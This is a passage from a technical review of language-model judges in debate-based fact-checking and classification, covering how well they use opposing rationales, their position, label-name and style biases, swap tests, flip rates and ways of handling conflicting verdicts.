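| GPT-3.5, prompted | Two rationales for each smaller claim (2026 system) | 47.7 | 19.5 |
| Trained | Two rationales (2024 system) | 61.2 | 30.5 |
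| Trained | Two rationales for each smaller claim (2026 system) | 64.3 | 31.6 |

In the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 29.7% as a prompted judge with two rationales, about 15 points lower than with none and below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. The label "half" may have contributed, because a judge that picks the stronger of a case for "true" and a case for "false" has no obvious reason to answer "half", which is correct for a third of the claims. Llama 2 wrote the rationales, and a trained judge that read rationales from the same model scored 60.1%, so the rationales contained useful information that GPT-3.5 failed to use.

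Other ablations of the 2024 system, also with Llama 2 as the debater, show where that information came from:

- With the extracted report sentences in place of the rationales, the trained judge scored 51.8%, about eight points less.
- When the debater received no report sentences and had to argue from memory, the score was 52.5%. With randomly chosen sentences, it was 56.4%.
- When the debater received the sentences for each side but no label to defend, the score was 56.0%.

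Retrieval and summarizing thus contributed about equally, and assigning a label contributed about half as much as either. A Llama model that other researchers had trained on the claims alone, with no reports or debate, scored 53.8% on RAWFC, nine points above GPT-3.5's direct answers. Comparing the complete system with an untrained model therefore overstates how much the rationales contribute.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 system provides stronger evidence that presenting two sides helps. In one ablation, GPT-3.5 wrote a single explanation of each smaller claim, taking whichever side its analysis favored. The trained judge's score fell from 65.7% to 55.9% on RAWFC, and from 32.1% to 29.5% on LIAR-RAW. (The complete system's scores in this comparison are slightly above the averages in the table.) A pair of explanations lets the judge decide between the sides instead of receiving only GPT-3.5's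 guess, which may be wrong. But a pair also gives the judge about twice as much text, and this comparison does not separate the two effects.

When GPT-3.5 replaced the trained judge in the 2026 system, it scored about three points above its direct baseline on RAWFC and almost six below it on LIAR-RAW. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the direct baseline had no access to the news reports. Compared with the version that read all the reports, the judge scored eight points higher on RAWFC and two points lower on LIAR-RAW. The baseline figures are also identical to those from 2024, when the researchers used an earlier version of GPT-3.5, so the small gain on RAWFC may partly reflect the newer model.

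The poor result on LIAR-RAW, only slightly better than the 16% or so expected from guessing, may be due to its six labels. Two opposing rationales can help a judge decide whether a claim is more true than false, but they contain no information about where PolitiFact draws the line between "barely-true" and "half-true". A judge can learn such distinctions by training on the 10,000 training claims, although even trained judges scored only about 31%.

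The improvement from the 2024 system to the 2026 system is less certain than it appears in the table. The 2024 scores are the best of ten runs, which favors that system, while the 2026 scores are averages of three. The 2026 paper reports very small p-values for the improvement, but they come from comparing five training runs of each system, so they account for random variation in training but not in which claims are in the test. With only 200 claims, a score near 64% has a margin of error of almost seven points, so the three-point gain on RAWFC might not hold on another 200.

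### Whether the true label gets the better rationale

Both fake-news systems rely on the assumption that the correct label gets the better rationale. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT rate the rationales for the RAWFC test claims from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for informativeness, then soundness.

| Correct label | Rationale for "false" | Rationale for "true" |
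|---|---|---|
| False | 4.06 / 4.21 | 3.95 / 3.88 |
| Half | 3.98 / 4.09 | 4.28 / 4.10 |
| True | 3.85 / 3.92 | 4.46 / 4.45 |

The rationale for the correct side scores higher for both true and false claims, as the assumption requires. However, its lead is much smaller for false claims (0.11 for informativeness and 0.33 for soundness) than for true ones (0.61 and 0.53). Rationales for "true" may have an advantage whether or not the claim is true. For half-true claims, where neither side is more correct, they score 0.30 higher on informativeness, perhaps because arguing that something happened gives a writer more to say than arguing that it didn't. If rationales for "true" do have this advantage, the assumption is weakest for false claims, which are the most important ones for a fake-news detector to catch.

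An average lead also doesn't reveal how often the correct rationale is the better one of its pair, which is what a judge depends on. Suppose the difference between the two ratings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. An average lead of 0.61 would then put the correct rationale ahead in about 73% of pairs, but a lead of 0.11 would do so in only 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. (The standard deviation is invented; the paper gives only averages.)

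For their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4 as the rater and two different models as debaters. The pattern was similar. On true claims, for instance, Llama 3.1's rationales for "true" averaged 4.33 for soundness and its rationales for "false" averaged 3.57. However, the rater may have learned in training whether a well-known claim is true, and may mark down the rationale for the wrong answer for that reason. The test would then measure what the rater had learned more than the quality of the writing.

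Some of the wrong rationales were very weak. For a false claim that the Supreme Court had ruled against Nancy Pelosi on impeachment, ChatGPT's case for "true" rested largely on Pelosi having called one of the justices "illegitimate". In another example, GPT-3.5 had to defend the statement that the purpose of the 22nd Amendment was to stop Franklin D. Roosevelt from being re-elected, but it wrote that the amendment was meant to limit the terms of all future presidents. A rationale that contradicts the statement it should defend makes the judge's task easy. A more capable debater might make a better case for the false label, which would reduce the true side's advantage.

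Poor evidence can also weaken the correct side. One claim was that a Harvard study had proved that Apple deliberately slows old iPhones to sell new ones. Snopes rated it "half", since some updates did slow phones with worn batteries. The sentences that the 2024 system extracted for the "false" side covered topics such as the health features of a new watch. The debater concluded that nothing in them supported the claim, and the system answered "false". The debater had treated irrelevant evidence as evidence against the claim, and the judge couldn't detect this because it had no access to the reports.

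### Claim checking with several rounds of debate

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the fairest test of a prompted judge among these studies. One debater supports a claim, another disputes it, and both see the same evidence. After each round, the judge either gives a verdict or asks for another round. The verdict can be "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", which includes claims that mislead by cherry-picking facts. The direct baseline is the same model with the same evidence, reasoning step by step before it answers.

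He and colleagues also included two controls for the extra computation. In one, three copies of the model check the claim separately and a majority vote decides. In the other, two copies work on the claim together without taking sides. The test used 500 real claims under three conditions: with the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, with evidence from an automatic search, and with no evidence. The scores are accuracy in percent.

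| Judge and method | Fact-checkers' evidence | Searched evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 64.2 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o, vote of three | 71.2 | 54.4 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o, cooperation | 75.2 | 57.0 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 75.8 | 57.4 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 61.4 | 45.6 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vote of three | 62.0 | 40.2 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cooperation | 62.0 | 45.4 | 35.8 |
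| Llama 3.1 8B, debate | 68.6 | 53.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained without debates | 80.4 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on debates | 83.4 | 72.0 | 65.0 |

With the fact-checkers' evidence, debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost 12 points. Debate helped, for example, with the claim that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. Some sources gave October 27, so the direct baseline answered "conflicting evidence". In the debate, one side argued that "confirmed" could refer to the day Barrett took up the post. This exposed the ambiguity, and the judge correctly decided that the claim was about the confirmation vote.

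Cooperation, however, helped GPT-4o almost as much as debate did. Debate led by only three claims out of 500 with the fact-checkers' evidence, two with searched evidence and five with none. These differences could easily be chance. For GPT-4o, most of the benefit seems to come from discussing the evidence at greater length, whether or not anyone takes a side.

Llama's results look better for debate, which beat cooperation by 6.6 to 10.2 points. But the debaters were always GPT-4o-mini, even when Llama was the judge, whereas in the cooperation and voting conditions Llama worked only with copies of itself. The Llama judge may therefore have benefited from another model's reading of the evidence rather than from hearing two sides. This problem doesn't affect GPT-4o in the same way, since its debaters were a smaller version of itself.

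With GPT-4o as judge and evidence from a search, checking one claim cost about 0.6 cents directly, 2.1 cents by debate and 2.8 cents by a vote of three. Debate was cheaper than the vote because GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, wrote the arguments. Debate was also more accurate than the vote whenever there was evidence, but six points less accurate without it.

Debate also made the prompted Llama judge more likely to wrongly avoid a definite verdict. When the evidence came from search, the share of claims wrongly labelled "conflicting evidence" rose from 12.6% to 26.2%, and the share wrongly labelled "not enough evidence" rose from 4.5% to 9.4%. He et al. suggest that the judge tended to avoid contradicting either debater. After training, the two rates fell to 1.5% and 2.0%.

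Training a judge on debates gave an accuracy of 83.4% with the fact-checkers' evidence, three points more than training on claims and evidence alone. But the debate judge was trained in two stages. It first learned from debates it had already judged correctly, then learned to prefer corrected verdicts to its own mistakes. The model trained without debates had no such second stage. After the first stage alone, the debate judge scored 81.2% with the fact-checkers' evidence, less than a point ahead of the other model, and 67.2% with evidence found by search, three points behind it. The second stage may therefore explain the final advantage better than the debates do.

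In the last column, the fully trained judge was right on 65% of claims when neither it nor the debaters had any evidence. Some of this accuracy may come from knowledge the models already had. But training also teaches a judge which verdicts are common, and a judge can score well by favoring the most common one, just as always answering "harmless" scores 65% on Harm-C. He and colleagues report accuracy but not macro-F1, so it is hard to tell how much of the score comes from favoring common verdicts.

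### Memorized answers and fairer comparisons

Many benchmark items have been on the web for years, so a model may have seen them and their labels during training. Wang and colleagues (2026) mention this as a possible reason why GPT-3.5 did fairly well on fact-checked claims when given no evidence. The two fake-news collections leave out reports published after the fact-checkers' verdicts, but that can't remove what a model has already memorized.

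Memorized answers can make debate look more or less useful than it would be on new claims. A judge that has memorized the verdict doesn't need the debate, so the debate appears to help less. The benefit can be overstated if a debater has memorized the verdict, because its rationale for the correct side may be better informed. Items that appeared after the models' training avoid both problems. The gardening forum could use last month's posts, labelled by its moderators.

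Another limitation is that the models are old. Even for the 2026 system, Wang and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 so that newer models' abilities would not obscure their method's contribution. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes when labelling directly, leaving fewer for a debate to correct. It might also be better at using the arguments, or at writing persuasive ones for the wrong label. The combined effect on accuracy is hard to predict from these results.

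A fairer benchmark would keep the judge, the items and the evidence the same, and compare two opposing rationales with several alternatives of similar length and cost:

- the judge's own reasoning, followed by a label
- a majority vote among several direct answers
- one rationale for whichever label its writer thinks correct
- two rationales by writers who are free to agree

If opposing rationales did better than all of these, the improvement could reasonably be credited to the opposition between them. He et al. came closest to this design, and the difference nearly disappeared with GPT-4o.

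It also helps to report how many individual verdicts changed, because two accuracy scores hide this. Suppose a debate corrects 40 of a judge's direct answers on 500 posts and spoils 25 others. Accuracy rises by 15 posts, or three points. If the debate made no real difference, each of the 65 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, and a gap of 15 or more between corrections and new mistakes would still occur about 8% of the time. With 20 corrected and 5 spoiled, the gain would again be three points, but a gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

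## Tests that swap the order or rename the sides

Researchers also look for position bias by counting changed verdicts. A swap test changes only the order of the two rationales, so a changed verdict comes from either the order or randomness in the judge's output.

### Separating content from position

Suppose the gardening forum's judge gives a probability *p* that a post is advertising. The log-odds of that label are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Let *q* be the log-odds that the judge would give on the content alone, and let *b* be its pull toward whichever rationale comes first. The pull helps "advertising" when that rationale comes first and hurts it when it comes second:

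- "advertising" first: *L*₁ = *q* + *b*
- "advertising" second: *L*₂ = *q* − *b*

Half the sum of the two results gives the content preference, and half the difference gives the position pull:

*q* = (*L*₁ + *L*₂) / 2 and *b* = (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / 2.

The verdict flips if *L*₁ and *L*₂ have opposite signs. This happens exactly when *b* is larger than *q*, ignoring their signs.

For example, let *q* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.9. With "advertising" first, the log-odds are 1.3, a probability of 0.79. With "advertising" second, they are −0.5, a probability of 0.38, so the judge labels the post advertising in only one of the two orders. Averaging the two log-odds gives 0.4, a corrected probability of 0.60, which weakly favors "advertising". On a more blatant advertisement with *q* = 2, the same pull would give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75, and the verdict would stay the same, because a steady position pull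 changes the verdict only in close cases.

Averaging the two probabilities directly gives 0.58 instead of 0.60. With two orders, both averages always fall on the same side of 0.5, so choosing between them affects the stated confidence but never the label.

A designer who always puts "advertising" first sees only the 1.3 and cannot tell how much of it comes from position. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting judges of paired answers, includes display order as a variable in its model because the comparisons a judge has made determine whether the effect of order can be estimated.

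The formulas also produce a value for *b* when the two runs differ only because of noise. A swap test therefore needs a companion test that runs the judge on the same prompt several times.

### Biases that a swap leaves in place

In this derivation, *q* includes everything that travels with a rationale when it moves. Good reasons travel with it, but so do its length, its tone and the label it supports. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, showed that comparisons alone cannot separate these parts. In their model, the log-odds that a judge prefers the first of two texts are

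(θ₁ − θ₂) + *c*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + κ.

Here θ is a text's quality, *x* records whether its wording is elaborate, *c* is the judge's preference for elaborate wording, and κ is the pull toward the first position. Swapping the texts reverses the sign of the first two terms but does not change κ, so a swap can be used to measure κ. It can't be used to measure *c*, because raising the assumed quality of every elaborate text by some amount and lowering *c* by the same amount leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged.

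In the example above, the preference of 0.4 might come from better reasons worth 0.4, or equally from weaker reasons worth −0.3 in elaborate wording worth 0.7. More data of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations. Xu and colleagues collected 48 sets of verdicts from real judges and found that the verdicts contained no information about *c*, even after a 26-fold increase in the number of comparisons. Trusted labels can distinguish between the explanations, and so can showing the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, because the quality then cancels out.

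A swap test also misses a general bias toward one label. If a judge labels too many posts as advertising, whether the rationale for that label comes first or second, its two verdicts agree and it passes the test. Comparing its verdicts with correct labels would expose the error.

### Flip rates and accuracy

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges of paired answers with three measures that supplement the flip rate:

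- Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same text wins in both orders. If the judge cannot declare a tie, it is 1 minus the flip rate.
- Repetition stability measures how steady the judge is on an unchanged prompt. For each item, it takes the share of runs that gave the commonest verdict, then averages these shares over all items. Verdicts of "advertising", "advertising" and "not advertising" give 2/3.
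- Preference fairness measures the direction of the flips. It runs from −1, when the first text wins every time, to 1, when the second does. Zero means that the flips favor neither position overall.

For two texts, Shi and colleagues' formula for preference fairness simplifies to the number of flips toward the second position minus the number toward the first, divided by the number of pairs.

Shi and colleagues measured repetition stability by running each prompt three times. With only two possible verdicts, at least two of the three runs must agree, and even a judge that chose at random would score 0.75 on average. The strongest judges scored above 0.95, so randomness explains few of their flips.

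None of these measures involves the correct label, and accuracy can hide a large position bias. Suppose a judge classifies 100 posts in both orders, with these invented results:

| | Posts | Correct with "advertising" first | Correct with "advertising" second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Right only with "advertising" first | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Right only with "advertising" second | 20 | 0 | 20 |
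| Wrong in both orders | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Accuracy is 60% in each order even though 40 verdicts flip, which can easily happen on a balanced test set. If the judge picks the first rationale on all 40 of these posts, and half of them are advertisements, it gets 20 right in each order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) states the general rule that when a verdict flips, the judge is correct in exactly one order, so swapping need not lower accuracy.

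On an unbalanced set, the same bias does affect accuracy. Suppose only 4 of the 40 posts are advertisements and the other 60 verdicts are unchanged. The judge then gets 44 posts right with "advertising" first and 76 with it second. Similar accuracy in both orders is therefore weak evidence against position bias, especially if the test set is balanced.

### Debates judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The fullest test of order and names on opposing arguments is now mainly of historical interest. Liu, Liu and He had late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge written debates between members of debate.org. Each debate had a Pro side and a Con side and lasted three to five rounds. The correct winner was the side that the audience found more convincing by more than two votes. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the audience, even if the winning side was wrong about the facts.

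On debate.org, Con spoke last in about 78% of debates and won about 60% of those in the sample. A judge that favored Con, or whoever spoke last, would therefore look fairly accurate. To measure such biases, Liu, Liu and He built a balanced set of 1,300 debates in which each side won half the time and spoke last half the time, in every combination. They then studied the effects of the order of the answer options, the names of the sides and who spoke last.

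**Order of the options.** This test kept the speeches in place and changed only the order in which the final instruction lists the judge's two possible answers. One condition always listed Con second, and the other used a random order. With Pro named A and Con named B, always listing Con second changed 86 of GPT-3.5's verdicts from Pro to Con and 25 from Con to Pro, compared with the random order. With the names P and C, the counts were 205 and 16. GPT-4 also favored the second option, with 54 changes to Con and 6 to Pro under the names A and B. A random order already puts Con second about half the time, so a full swap would probably have changed more verdicts. The test does not show what happens when the two rationales themselves trade places.

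**Names of the sides.** Liu, Liu and He also swapped the names, so that Pro became B and Con became A, with the options in random order. A judge that answers "B" under both namings has changed its winner to follow the name. The table gives the number of such debates in the balanced set.

| Names | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 178 followed B, 59 followed A | 36 followed B, 4 followed A |
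| P and C | 99 followed C, 166 followed P | 134 followed C, 6 followed P |
| 1 and −1 | 556 followed −1, 33 followed 1 | 166 followed −1, 11 followed 1 |
| Pro and Con | 298 followed "Con", 147 followed "Pro" | 581 followed "Con", 6 followed "Pro" |

Both models leaned toward the side labeled B, −1 or "Con", but when the labels were P and C, one model leaned toward P and the other toward C. When the sides were labeled 1 and −1, GPT-3.5 changed its choice of winner in almost half the debates.

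The results for "Pro" and "Con" are harder to interpret because calling the Pro side "Con" contradicts its speeches, which may lead the judge to confuse the two sides. But a judge that went by the speeches and ignored the names would change its winner in both directions, whenever it thought either side had won. GPT-4 made 581 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, which suggests that it also preferred the word "Con".

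The labels M and N caused little bias in GPT-3.5. Like A and B, they are next to each other in the alphabet, but people rarely use them to label items in a list. Liu, Liu and He conclude that the bias toward B comes from how people usually use the letters.

These preferences affected accuracy unevenly. On 1,500 debates in their natural proportions, GPT-3.5 scored 82.0% with A and B but 72.1% with 1 and −1. GPT-4 had its best score, 86.2%, with 1 and −1. That may be because −1 stood for Con, which won more often, so a bias toward −1 would often have produced the right answer. A designer who chose names by accuracy alone could therefore choose a bias that happens to suit the test set.

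**Asking for the loser.** When the prompt asked who had lost instead of who had won, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.9%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 82.0% to 37.7%. GPT-3.5 would have scored about 18% if it had kept naming the winner. Its F1 score, which averages the two outcomes in proportion to how common they are, was 24.7%. This F1 score and the 37.7% accuracy are consistent with GPT-3.5 answering "B" in roughly nine debates out of ten, which would mean that its answers mostly reflected its preference for that letter.

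**Last speaker.** A judge that agreed perfectly with the audience would pick the last speaker in half of the balanced debates. When the sides were named A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 64% of them and GPT-4 in 55%. This effect comes from the course of the debate, not from where the final instruction lists the options. A swap test cannot isolate it, because a closing speech that answers earlier speeches makes no sense if it comes first, so Liu, Liu and He could only compare different debates with different last speakers.

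After both the names and the order of the options were randomized on the balanced set, GPT-3.5 still leaned toward Pro and GPT-4 toward Con. Swapping and renaming cannot correct this preference for one side's stance.

They also ran a small trial in which they asked GPT-3.5 to explain its evaluation before giving a verdict, which earlier research had suggested reduces position bias. The explanation seemed to add a bias toward Pro, which offset the bias toward Con when Con came second. A total that looks fair can therefore result from two biases that happen to cancel, and they may not cancel on other debates.

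### Telling a name from a position

A single swap can mislead if the first option is always labelled A and the second always B. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found this in *Your LLM Judge may be biased* when they had a small Llama 2 model label film reviews as positive or negative by choosing between two lettered options, without rationales. With "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", the model got 100% of the positive reviews right but only 15% of the negative ones.

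It might have been favoring the word "positive", the last option or the letter B. Papadatos and Freedman separated these explanations in two steps:

1. They exchanged the words, giving "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative". The model now favored "negative", which ruled out a taste for positive answers. The last option and the letter B both remained possible.
2. They listed B above A. The model now favored the first option, which was B, so the letter was responsible.

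With the letters replaced by P for positive and N for negative, the model classified 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones correctly. Half the reviews were positive and half negative, so overall accuracy rose from about 58% to about 86%. A user who had tried only the first exchange would have wrongly blamed the position and randomized it.

### Order tests in debate classifiers

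Few builders of debate classifiers have published a proper swap test. Lin and colleagues say that order made little difference to their prompted judges, but they don't report a flip rate or the accuracy for the reversed order.

It is also unclear whether the comparison used individual verdicts or overall scores. Two of the three test sets are almost evenly split between harmful and harmless memes, so a strong position bias could leave accuracy nearly unchanged. LLaVA's accuracy with two rationales was only 56–58%, and if it were 57% in both orders, up to 86% of verdicts could still change when the order is swapped.

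They do publish a table on the order of the rationales, but it concerns the small trained judge:

| Order for the trained judge | Harm-C | Harm-P | FHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" first | 85.6% | 88.4% | 71.4% |
| "Harmful" first | 85.0% | 90.2% | 71.0% |

A trained judge can learn either order of the rationales, so similar accuracy under two fixed orders shows only that both work as input formats. It is weak evidence of how order affects a prompted judge, which has had no such training. Even when accuracy is similar, changing the order can change the verdict on many individual memes.

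*Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) reports changes in verdicts as well as scores. Its system uses GPT-4o to debate whether a news item is real or fake. Five judges each divide seven points between the sides, and the side with more of the 35 points wins. In a test on 100 real and 100 fake items, reversing which side spoke first changed 12 of the 200 verdicts, and renaming the sides from "Affirmative" and "Negative" to "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed 9. In each of these cases, the score moved by five points or less, so the changed verdicts came from close debates, as the derivation predicts.

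A flip rate of 6% is low, but its cause is uncertain. When the other side speaks first, the debaters write new speeches, so the judges no longer compare the same two texts. The debaters also write with some randomness, so rerunning a debate in the same order would probably change a few verdicts too. Han and colleagues don't report how many, or whether the 12 changes they found after swapping the order favored the first speaker or the last. Their result is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the judges have a small position bias.

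### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most newer measurements come from judges that compare two answers or summaries instead of opposing rationales, but they cover many more models.

Shi and colleagues, who extended their tests with newer models in 2025, found that answer order can affect the same judge very differently on two tasks. On general chatbot questions, Claude 3 Haiku chose the same winner in both orders 57% of the time, and its inconsistent choices favored the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. On software-development tasks, its consistency fell to 23%, and nearly all its inconsistent choices favored the second answer. GPT-4 was consistent on 82–83% of pairs in both sets, with almost no overall position bias on the chatbot questions and a moderate bias toward the first answer on the software tasks.

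Shi and colleagues also found that judges were less consistent when the two answers were closer in quality. This fits the derivation, but their evidence is partly circular. They measured the quality gap by how far an answering model's win rate was from 50%, counting each flipped verdict as half a win. A judge that flipped every verdict would therefore give every model a win rate of 50% and a measured quality gap of zero.

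In spring 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 departed from an even split between positions by 0.4 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 by 9.4. Norman and colleagues had predicted that the last three would stay below 5 points because they are reasoning models, but only Gemini did.

A judge can favor each position equally often and still have a high flip rate. If 20 of 100 verdicts flip toward the first position and 20 toward the second, the departure from an even split is zero, although 40 verdicts depend on the order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) gives an example from judges that score answers against a list of criteria. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had the least overall bias toward any place in the list, but balancing the order instead of fixing it still changed the top answer for 21–38% of prompts.

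The same model can even lean in opposite directions in different studies, as these results show:

| Study and material | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues: chatbot answers, departure from an even split | 4.7 points | 4.1 points | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues: factual answers, pull in log-odds | 0.84 toward second | 0.05 toward first | 0.08 toward second |
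| BayesJudge: summaries, pairs where one position won in both orders | 273 second, 27 first | 794 second, 1 first | 68 second, 38 first |
| The Coin Flip Judge?: questions where the first answer usually won | 21 of 29 | not tested | not tested |

The last two rows come from *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical method for assessing judges, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study of two OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer in one study and the second in two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no position bias on factual answers but an extreme one on summaries. Both the prompts and the material differed, so these studies cannot show which caused the change. They do show that a bias figure from someone else's benchmark is a poor guide to how a judge will behave with a new prompt. People don't lean the same way in every debate either. The human judges in the detective debates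 of Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues favored the first speaker, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had favored the last.

A capable judge can have a strong position bias and still make few mistakes. Xu and colleagues estimated that Claude Opus 4.8 has a bias of 1.36 log-odds toward the first answer, which means it would pick the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time. The estimate comes from a single set of answers, so the exact figure is uncertain. The model still correctly found the five best answers in a set of 30, presumably because its preference for their content usually outweighed the position bias. The same bias could cause more errors on a forum where many posts are borderline.

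### When swapping helps and when it hurts

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; not the study by Shi and colleagues) compared this with other remedies on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Soumik first measured position bias by showing the judges 50 pairs of identical answers. The shares of wins for the answer shown first and the answer shown second never differed by more than 0.04, which Soumik calls negligible. But the judges could declare a tie, the obvious verdict on two identical texts. Opposing rationales are never identical, and a judge that has to choose one cannot declare a tie when the decision is close. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, which paired different answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash departed from an even split by 12.5 points, or 0.25 on Soumik's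 scale.

Swapping had opposite effects on Soumik's two benchmarks. The table gives agreement with the human labels, in percent, before and after the change.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
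| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

MT-Bench consists of ordinary chatbot answers, and its human raters could also declare a tie. When the judge's verdict changes with the order, the answers are often about equally good, so "tie" is sometimes the correct label. Agreement rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points, though most of these gains could be due to chance.

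In LLMBar, one answer is always better and the other has a misleading surface appeal, so a tie is always wrong. Agreement fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Apart from random variation between runs, the method could only lower agreement, because it turns some right verdicts into ties and never replaces a wrong verdict with a right one. The drop comes from counting ties as errors and does not mean that the judge's verdicts got worse when it read the pair again. It also shows that GPT-4o's verdicts depended on the order for at least 11% of pairs, even though its measured bias on identical answers was tiny.

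Better reasoning can prevent some conflicts. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to reason step by step and score each answer against five criteria, ties after swapping fell from 32.8% to 12.5% on MT-Bench, and its agreement with people rose to 69.5%. On LLMBar, step-by-step reasoning in a single order worked best for Claude, raising its agreement from 74.0% to 87.0%. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had older models rank debate arguments by strength, and likewise found that reasoning instructions and worked examples reduced the effect of position. Neither study shows that reasoning removes the effect, and the doubts Liu, Liu and He raised about GPT-3.5 are a reason to repeat the swap test after any prompt change.

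### Averaging, calling a tie or abstaining

A two-label classifier has to decide what to do with a conflict. For the judge in the earlier 100-post example, the options compare as follows:

| Policy | Judge calls | Posts labelled | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Both orders, average | 200 | 100 | 40 to 80 |
| Both orders, abstain on conflict | 200 | 60 | 40 |

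Averaging is best when every item needs a label and the judge provides usable probabilities. Its accuracy depends on the 40 conflicting posts. If the judge's content preference is right on 28 of them, the total is 68 correct. If that preference is no better than chance, the total is about 60, and the second call removes the position bias without improving accuracy. Averaging also fails when a judge reasons first and then gives probabilities near 0 and 1, because two confident verdicts for opposite labels average to about 0.5 and leave the case undecided.

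Treating conflicting verdicts as a tie makes sense only if a tie can be the correct answer, as it can when people rate two chatbot replies. A forum post either breaks the rule or doesn't, so "tie" can't be the correct answer and would have to mean something else. In a fake-news system, it would be a mistake to turn conflicting verdicts into "half true", because the verdicts can also conflict when a claim is plainly false but the judge lacks information about it.

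Abstaining suits a system in which people can label the posts the judge leaves undecided. In the example, moderators have to read 40 of every 100 posts. The judge labels the other 60 and gets 40 right, which raises its accuracy on the posts it labels from 60% to 67%. It still mislabels the other 20, and swapping the order doesn't reveal these errors because the judge gives the same wrong answer both times. If a missed advertisement does little harm, the forum may prefer to average the results from the two orders so that moderators don't have to read the 40 posts.

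Judging each case once, with the rationales in random order, takes the fewest calls and is enough when only totals matter. For example, a forum estimating what share of its posts are advertisements can tolerate order-induced errors that roughly cancel out. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* similarly recommends random shuffling when the only aim is to improve the correlation between a judge's scores and human ones. Random order does not correct individual verdicts, however, so the forum could still remove a member's post because of the order in which the rationales appeared.

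A designer can also reserve the second call for close cases. Suppose a trial run shows a steady pull of 0.9 toward the first rationale. With "advertising" first, reversing the order lowers the log-odds by 1.8, so only posts with log-odds between 0 and 1.8, or probabilities between 0.50 and 0.86, can flip. The software can skip the second call for the rest. In practice the pull varies between items, so the range should be wider. *Will the Judge Flip?* describes another method, which predicts which verdicts will flip from the model's internal activations during the first call. For four judges, a simple classifier using these activations outperformed predictors without access to them. This method requires a model whose internals the designer can inspect, which rules out most commercial judges.

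Debates with several turns take more model calls to test. Swapping two finished rationales requires one extra judge call, but changing who speaks last requires a whole new debate. If each side speaks three times, the new debate adds six debater calls and one judge call. For such debates, it is usually more practical to assign the last speech at random and check the totals for each side.

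## Tests that change how an argument is written

To test whether a judge favors long, scholarly or emphatic writing, researchers rewrite one of the rationales in a different style and check whether the verdict changes. A swap test cannot detect this bias because each rationale keeps its style when the order changes.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the gardening forum's debater argues that the tomato post is an advertisement because it names a brand, quotes a price and mentions delivery. A tester could add "any experienced moderator will see this at once" without changing the three reasons. The addition adds no information about the post, so it should not affect the verdict.

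The tester has to add them to the true side and the false side in turn. Let *q* be the log-odds that the judge gives the true label when both rationales are plain, and let *s* be the pull of the added words toward the rationale that contains them:

- words added to the true side: *q* + *s*
- words added to the false side: *q* − *s*

If the added words make the judge more likely to choose a rationale, *s* is positive, and they cause extra mistakes only when added to the false rationale. If they make the judge less likely to choose it, they cause extra mistakes only when added to the true one, so a test that adds words only to false rationales will miss this bias and may record it as an improvement.

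In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (October 2026) added invented citations to one of two chatbot answers and asked five 2026 models which answer was better. The median accuracy was 67% without a citation, 89% with one on the worse answer and 31% with one on the better answer. Anyone who had tested citations only on the worse answer would have concluded that fake citations make judges more accurate.

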